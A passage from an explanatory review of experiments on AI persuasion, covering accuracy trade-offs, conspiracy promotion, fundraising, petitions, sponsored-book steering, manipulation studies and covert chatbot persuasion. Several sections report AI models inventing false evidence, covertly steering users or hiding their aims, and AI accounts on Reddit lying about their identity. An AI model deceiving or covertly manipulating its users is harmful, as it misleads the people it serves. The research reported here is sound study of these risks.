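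On balance, the evidence still suggests that supplying information is an important part of how AI persuades. The *Levers* result comes from random assignment, a far larger sample and hundreds of issues rather than two. Lin and colleagues found that chatbots lost much of their effect when they could not use facts, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters by limiting the AI to human speed and length. But the benchmark shows that telling a model to use facts doesn't reliably make it more persuasive. Newer models may already make so many claims that asking for more adds little. This wouldn't explain why GPT-5 became less persuasive. That may have more to do with the instruction displacing other tactics, such as the model's unusually frequent suggestions for action.

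Both studies suggest that post-training affects persuasiveness more than size does among leading models. It seems to affect both how persuasive a model is by default and how it responds to a given instruction, so a prompt that works on one model needs to be retested on another.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from what the models had told people, and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate.

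The most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. With the facts instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Using the reward model lowered open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no detectable gain in persuasion.

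The 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the whole study. Participants in those conversations therefore read, on average, nearly seven inaccurate claims rather than about one, and roughly 16 accurate claims rather than about five.

Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so this trade-off isn't a general law. Falsehoods may also be a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason those conversations were persuasive. A model that keeps making claims about a subject may run out of well-supported facts and start to guess. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence, it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points,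 so the experiment hardly tests how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Housing and tax policy have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader rarely needs to invent any, but conspiracy theories are a harder test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false.

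The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 0–100 scale, from before the conversation to after it. There was no control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change without persuasion.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
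| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the model was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. The standard safeguards made almost no difference, and the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant began 49% sure that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and became 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the figure dropped to 10%. On average, corrections also left people less convinced than they had been at the start, but someone deceived outside an experiment might never receive a correction.

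Instructing the model to be accurate made it about 60% less successful at promoting theories but barely affected its success at refuting them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't argue for it at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the others, the model kept 64% of its usual effect. By these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the drop in success, and failures to argue for the theory account for the rest.

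The number of checkable claims about the theory barely changed, averaging 12.6 per conversation without the instruction and 12.0 with it. So the content of the claims matters as well as their number, at least when the facts do little to support the persuader's case.

Some of the effect remained because true statements can mislead. A model can report that a government once ran a secret experiment on its citizens, and let the listener conclude that it is running another. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and checking each claim separately won't detect it.

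Their fourth experiment tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 because it usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so its result reflects unwillingness rather than a lack of skill. Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude was the most persuasive and also had the lowest share of false claims, at 41% compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but making more false claims clearly didn't guarantee more persuasion.

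The researchers also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. The percentage willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 points after a model argued against it, but rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, an increase that could have been chance. The posts were never published, so these results measure only stated intentions.

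### Knowing that it is an AI

Persuasion may also depend on who people think they are talking to. In debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants agreed more with opponents they believed were AI. The cause is unclear, according to FBK Magazine, which is published by a co-author's institute. People who had changed their minds may have decided afterwards that such a good argument must have come from an AI.

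*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that avoid this problem. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person. The conversations covered matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had said that an AI's position is fixed or that it can't really hold an opinion, so participants may have seen little point in arguing with one.

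Tormala and Lu found a similar effect but explained it differently. According to Stanford University (2025), people in their study were more open to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. The effect may not extend to every subject. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a 2025 experiment in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. Counterarguments probably matter less when the other side has most of the evidence.

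The label can't explain why Claude outperforms Grok, since both are plainly chatbots. It does matter for rules requiring political chatbots to identify themselves. People would know they were talking to a chatbot, but on this evidence the chatbot might be just as persuasive, or slightly more so.

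## Can AI change what people buy, sign and pay for?

Most of the experiments so far ended with people rating their own opinions. People can change a rating without giving anything up, but donating costs money and signing a petition usually means giving a name and email address, so someone can change their mind and still do neither. People also act without changing their minds. Someone who already wants to protect trees may sign a petition just because a volunteer asked, and an attitude survey would show no effect.

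Researchers measure behaviour by giving participants something to lose. They pay a bonus and ask for part of it back, link to a real petition, or offer a choice between a product and cash. The sums rarely exceed a few pounds, but participants who only want to please the researchers at least have to give up some money to do so.

### A contest with professional fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations instead of attitudes in the last of their four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation with a canvasser, Claude Opus 4.6, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

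Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, and Claude raised it by 21.3. Claude's lead was 14.7 points, or about 15p per person, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. Even if those extra donors had all given the whole pound, they would account for only 6.0 of the 14.7 points, so most of the lead came from people giving larger amounts.

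The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the 14.7-point difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points. An AI effect 14.7 points larger would be about 11 times the canvassers' effect at the low end of that range and about twice their effect at the high end.

It isn't clear why Claude did so well. The team had told it to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on 14 statements about possible reasons for giving, such as emotion, expected regret or having a definite plan to donate, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Higher scores on every statement don't single out one reason, since people who have just given away most of a pound may rate everything about the conversation highly. The experiment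 also didn't test a version of Claude slowed to human speed, so it can't show whether Claude did better simply because it said more, as seemed to happen in the political debates.

The stakes were low, too. Participants had only just received the pound, and giving up a small windfall is easier than agreeing to a monthly payment. (About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.)

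### Changing minds and collecting signatures

Claude's instructions came from an earlier study of what moves people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to get each participant to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects ranging from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked to sign.

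Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised the share of their bonus that participants donated to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9 percentage points.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both were indistinguishable from zero. Because these correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, they don't mean that people who changed their minds then refused to sign.

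On their own, these correlations are weak evidence. With 15 data points, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and with eight data points the range is wider. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for anything to correlate with.

Better evidence comes from the instructions, which the researchers assigned at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were almost equal, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the same instruction was among the best of the eight for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, adding 16.2 points to the signing rate. Asking people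 to plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the other strategies added the most, at 23.7.

So the fact-heavy style that won in *Levers* and beat the debaters is a poor choice for a petition drive, although even the worst strategy worked. One likely reason is that opinions moved mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A woman who has opposed pig crates for years doesn't need more evidence, but she may need a push to sign today. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation, as distinct from persuasion. An experiment that records only opinions will largely miss it, and may rank chatbots in the wrong order for a campaign that wants signatures.

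### Steering shoppers

A shopping assistant often chooses which options the customer sees, a power that a political chatbot lacks. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues gave people a hypothetical choice between two products and had GPT-4 quietly favour one. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and 39% didn't notice the steering.

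Two years later, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a more realistic test, described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Their software randomly labelled a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a shopper unaffected by promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

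| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

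The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly promotional chatbot noticed any bias, but those who did could usually identify the books it had favoured.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to sell. The models then wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did. The models rarely made things up. The researchers did not randomly assign these tactics, so the link may not be causal, but a causal link is plausible. A shopper looking at five unfamiliar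 novels may know only what the chatbot has written about them, whereas a voter usually knows something about the other side of an argument. A remark that one novel "starts slowly" can therefore be enough for the shopper to rule it out.

After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been persuaded to pick a book valued it as much as those who had chosen freely. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, although the average price in the catalogue was $7.40. The chatbots influenced a choice that people cared little about, and didn't make them keener to have a book. A publisher would still make money from this influence whenever a customer switched from a rival's title.

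### Do warnings help?

People who saw the warning and "Sponsored" labels chose sponsored options 5.7 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. The team tested the labels two weeks after the unlabelled version, with newly recruited participants, so the labels may not be the only reason the results differed.

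A more revealing warning has reduced AI persuasion in politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. The label added almost no information, since at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim, and for them the effect fell to 6.3 points.

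This experiment measured only attitudes, so it is uncertain whether showing shoppers the instructions would protect them equally well. A participant who distrusts a political chatbot can keep their old opinion, but a shopper who distrusts the assistant still has to choose a book and may have only its descriptions to go on.

### Real sales and overdue debts

Companies can run such experiments on actual customers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports trials involving millions of users at a large international online retailer in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%. More people made a purchase, but the average purchase was no larger, and customers returned goods no more often. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect on sales.

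This probably reflects helpfulness at least as much as persuasion, although Fang and colleagues couldn't separate the two. A customer who can find out whether a coat runs small is more likely to buy it. The comparison group had nobody to ask, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot outsells a human assistant. (Two of the researchers were consultants to the retailer and a third worked for it.)

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), however, found that AI callers were substantially worse than human callers at getting borrowers to make overdue payments. Handing the borrowers over to people after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later those borrowers had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than borrowers who had dealt only with people. The paper came out in March 2025, before the release of the model that beat the canvassers, so newer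 systems may do better. But the task also differs in ways that could favour people. The calls were spoken, which limits how much information an AI can deliver, and a promise to a machine may feel less binding.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues set out to separate manipulation from other persuasion, which none of the experiments above tried to do. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). In each country, they ran one study on public policy, one on investment and one on health.

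Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or said which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Cards.** The control group turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one option.
- **Hidden goal.** Gemini tried to win the participant over to one option without revealing this aim. Its instructions told it not to deceive or to invent information.
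- **Hidden goal plus manipulation.** Gemini had the same kind of aim, along with instructions to use manipulative tactics.

The cards were also one-sided, so the studies measure what a conversation adds to reading biased material. This is a harder test than comparing the conversation with a neutral chat.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and were asked whether they wanted to do two things. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus of about a dollar on the allocation they had chosen. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

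The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome. "Strengthened view" covers people who began neutral or on the persuader's side and moved at least halfway to that end of the scale. "Switched sides" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal plus manipulation |
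|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
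| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini outperformed the cards most in finance and least in health. In health, the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company's own summary, concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another.

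The quality of the cards may explain part of this. The finance cards strengthened the views of only 17% of people, compared with 58% for the health cards, which looked like reviews from ordinary users. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened more people's views in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but the health cards it was compared with were much more persuasive. Gemini also seems to have performed worse in health conversations, which participants rated as more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics may have made it stick closely to the information it had.

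As in the petition study, changed opinions didn't reliably lead to action. The manipulative version got more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but it got hardly any more people to pay for one. In finance, people became more willing to stake their bonus but not to consult an adviser, perhaps because they felt they had already received advice.

Results also differed between countries on all 12 measures. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to make commitments about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views. But these tests combine people who read cards with people who talked to Gemini, so they show that Indian participants were more willing to commit in general, not that Gemini had more influence over them.

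### Why counting tactics isn't enough

Telling Gemini to manipulate made manipulative tactics far more common in the policy conversations, but it didn't lead significantly more people to change their views, sign or donate.

One possible reason is that some tactics put people off. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. A total count therefore combines tactics that may help with tactics that may hurt. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. No tactic was significantly associated with what people signed or donated. Another possible reason is that most of the persuasion came from the one-sided arguments, which both versions made.

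The count is also unreliable. The language model that did the counting was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a harder set of borderline replies. Such errors would weaken any correlation between the count and success, even if the tactics mattered. Using simulated participants distorts the count further, roughly doubling it for the manipulative version.

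Outside politics, the instruction to manipulate sometimes helped. It strengthened more people's views in finance and health, and got more people to switch supplements. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, and the version without the instruction was also told not to deceive. The gains may therefore have come from greater freedom to mislead rather than from appeals to fear or guilt.

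Counting tactics was more informative in the bookshop. The chatbot told to avoid notice used fewer tactics and sold fewer sponsored books than the openly promotional one, and differences in tactics statistically accounted for 57% of that gap. Salvi and colleagues had counted how differently the models treated sponsored and unsponsored books, a measure designed for shopping. A general list of manipulative tactics may leave out whatever works in a particular setting, and researchers can only find that out by measuring what people do.

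A developer that counts only tactics could therefore train a model to stop frightening people and release it with a lower count, even though it changes just as many minds. It might change more if the fear had been putting people off. Measuring only outcomes doesn't distinguish a donation won with honest facts from one won through guilt. A test for harmful manipulation needs to measure both tactics and outcomes in the same conversations with real people.

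## How much of the effect survives in ordinary life?

Almost all of the experiments so far measured people's views or choices minutes after a conversation that researchers had paid them to have. Outside a study, the effect can shrink because people drift back to their old view, or because they never have the conversation at all. A rough formula combines the two:

average change = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

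Suppose a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 10 points, 5% of voters talk to it, and 40% of the effect remains on polling day. The average change across all voters is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.4 points, and so would reaching twice as many voters. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness to a mass campaign.

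### How quickly do people drift back?

For the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders included three political experiments. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants from those experiments rated the same issues again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could have been chance. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. About a seventh of the AI's effect remained, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 25%.

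The two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If it kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only about 1% would be left after five months. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and issues. Still, it is hard to explain an effect that lasts this long as participants saying what researchers wanted to hear.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a pilot in which a smaller effect faded over about nine weeks. For about a week in July 2026, a chatbot told some users that social media benefits mental health and gave others a balanced account. Users who heard the one-sided case were more favourable to social media than the others by 0.17 SD at the time, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, when the difference was no longer significant. However,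 after eight weeks they were still less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

Changes in beliefs about facts may generally last longer than changes in opinion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. The reduction was still there two months later.

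Fading also matters less when the persuader wants a single action. A charity keeps the money it has raised, even if the donor's enthusiasm fades within a week. Getting the donor to give again is harder. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the fundraising experiment a new £1 months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect. The AI's lead had shrunk from 14.7 percentage points to 1.4, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

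A chatbot that people use every day could in principle renew a persuasive effect before it faded. Velez and colleagues' main experiment tested this kind of repeated persuasion, and whether the topic would come up often enough for the persuasion to work.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 of them on a chatbot platform built to resemble ChatGPT. It ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used, and spent four weeks getting used to the new one through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

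- 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks.
- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

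The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot one or two sentences of argument about UBI, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because conversations about work and money offer many chances to bring it up. They also paid each participant $4 for every week with at least ten conversations.

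Even so, UBI came up much less often than the team had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen UBI mentioned. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
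|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Median words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from zero to 0.069 SD. Even the top of that range is less than a fifth of the overt effect. The models were capable of larger effects. In a trial before the launch, one conversation about UBI moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

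### Was exposure the main problem?

The covert figure is an average over the whole group, including the 40% who never came across UBI. If the hidden instruction had no effect on those people, the entire shift came from the other 60%, and the effect per exposed person is

0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 SD.

This is still less than a sixth of 0.36. Velez and colleagues make a stricter version of the calculation, which counts only people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. The hidden instruction raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. Their estimate is 0.068 SD, a little under a fifth of the overt effect.

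The overt conversation was therefore more than ten times as effective overall, and about six times as effective per exposed person. People who never came across the topic account for less than a factor of two, so most of the gap must come from the message's small effect on people who received it.

One likely reason is that the message was a short remark about UBI in a conversation about household budgets, rather than several minutes of argument. In earlier experiments, the most persuasive chatbots were those that supplied a lot of information. The chatbot also tended to concede UBI's benefits before arguing against it, which probably weakened its case with most users, who already supported UBI.

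Repeated persuasion doesn't seem to have made up for this. The researchers used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many openings they would give the chatbot. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Two short remarks may be too few for a difference to show.

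The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the survey measured the overt effect immediately, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the chatbot's last remark about UBI weeks earlier. Among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, almost three times the overall figure. These people may differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with the effect fading over time.

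The team had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows, therefore, how much of the overt effect would have lasted. If about 40% had remained after a month, as in *Levers*, it would have been about 0.14 SD, which is two and a half times the covert effect per exposed person rather than six times. This estimate is rough because the 40% comes from other issues and another country. The overt conversation would probably still have had the larger effect, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures.

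### What a less restrained chatbot could do

A company that wanted to influence its users could give its chatbot a stronger instruction, or use post-training to make it more persuasive, which Velez and colleagues did not try. But it would be more likely to annoy its customers. Even the restrained version made users rate the chatbot as more biased and left them 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not send fewer messages during the experiment, but they were paid to stay. As the table shows, users were far more likely to notice persuasion in the overt conversation.

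The choice of a single topic also matters, and it probably made the covert effect larger. Voters who have argued about abortion for twenty years would be harder to persuade than people who have barely thought about UBI, and abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform. But a company could slant its chatbot's answers on many subjects towards one party. Each answer would then need only a small effect, and there would be far more opportunities to influence users. Velez and colleagues reply that a broad slant would also be easier for outsiders to detect, because they could ask the chatbot the same questions every month and compare its answers, though this would work only if someone ran such checks regularly.

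### Is AI persuasion missing from real elections?

The experiment fits a wider argument that AI doesn't persuade people in the world on the scale seen in studies. Tadepalli (2026) looks for such persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026 in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, of which Republicans spent about 90%. Tadepalli argues that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the adverts had changed many minds. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

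This is weak evidence about chatbots. AI can make a video cheaper to produce, but the largest effects in studies came from conversations. The polls are also an imprecise measure of persuasion. If a voter was persuaded in September, an October poll could already have included the change. A four-point polling error in the other direction could hide a one-point effect.

Text messages resemble the experiments more closely. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), software companies now train bots to sound like a particular candidate and hold text conversations with thousands of voters at once. People in the industry disagree about whether this will transform campaigning or just annoy people. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using the technology to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

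According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. In the UBI experiment, the overt conversation brought 21 more people in every hundred onto the chatbot's side. If each long conversation worked as well, the campaign would gain between 36 and 71 supporters, or less than 0.1% of the voters it contacted. If everyone who replied were persuaded at that rate, it would gain about 360. That could decide a very close race, but these estimates assume that voters are as easy to move on a candidate as on UBI and that the effect lasts until they vote.

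A low reply rate is better evidence about text messages than about AI, since a human volunteer might have received no more replies. But it supports Simon's (2026) view, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign could therefore persuade about 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters with the same budget. This saving is useful but modest, given that AI makes the conversation itself almost free.

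Many people also don't want to talk about politics with an AI. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to.

At least one test suggests that AI models can be highly persuasive outside paid studies. Linch describes how researchers from Zurich covertly had GPT-4o post on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where users state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI accounts were more successful than about 98% of real users. In an OpenAI test that asked paid raters to judge arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts also lied about who was writing, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Few research teams would allow such deception in an ordinary experiment.

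Experiments can therefore understate as well as overstate what an unscrupulous persuader could achieve. But ChangeMyView users have asked to hear the other side, and campaigns find it hard to get an audience like that. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to this result, and puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include mass campaigns and building relationships.

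### Campaigns that are hard to see

People who run covert campaigns have a strong motive to use AI and no reason to publish their results. The early campaigns that investigators caught mostly failed. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, and Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

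More recent operations still seem to use AI largely to produce material. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that between them used fake journalists and a think tank to spread their messages. According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), AI can increase the quantity and quality of such material, but it is still unclear whether it changes public opinion. Covert operations may be starting to use the conversational methods that did best in experiments, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that they now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public.

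AI-made material also does not necessarily dominate what voters see. *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections* (Chauchard and Garimella, 2026) examined images from the 2024 election that WhatsApp users in Uttar Pradesh, India, had donated. At least 1.1% were AI-generated, and most of these were harmless, such as greetings and devotional pictures. Image generators have improved a lot since then, so the share may well be higher now.

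Seeing no effects is less reassuring when fewer people are looking for them. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes the US government's dismantling of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which worked on foreign propaganda. Opinion surveys could also miss the effect a campaign is meant to have. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. To study this, researchers at Clemson University tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president as they moved through social media and into Google searches. An invented scandal can dominate a week of news even if most people doubt it, but that would not be counted as a success in any of the experiments on attitudes.

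### People who ask for political advice

The limit on attention is weakest when users raise politics themselves, which they seem to do rarely. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. But a small share of conversations can reach a large share of people. In Velez and colleagues' own experiment, 3.4% of conversations reached 60% of the covert group within eight weeks.

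Velez and colleagues expect the people who raise politics with chatbots to be those who follow it most closely, whose opinions are usually the hardest to change. Their opinions may be easier to change in local contests, where even a keen voter may know nothing about the candidates. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar candidate has no settled opinion to defend and wants to hear the answer.

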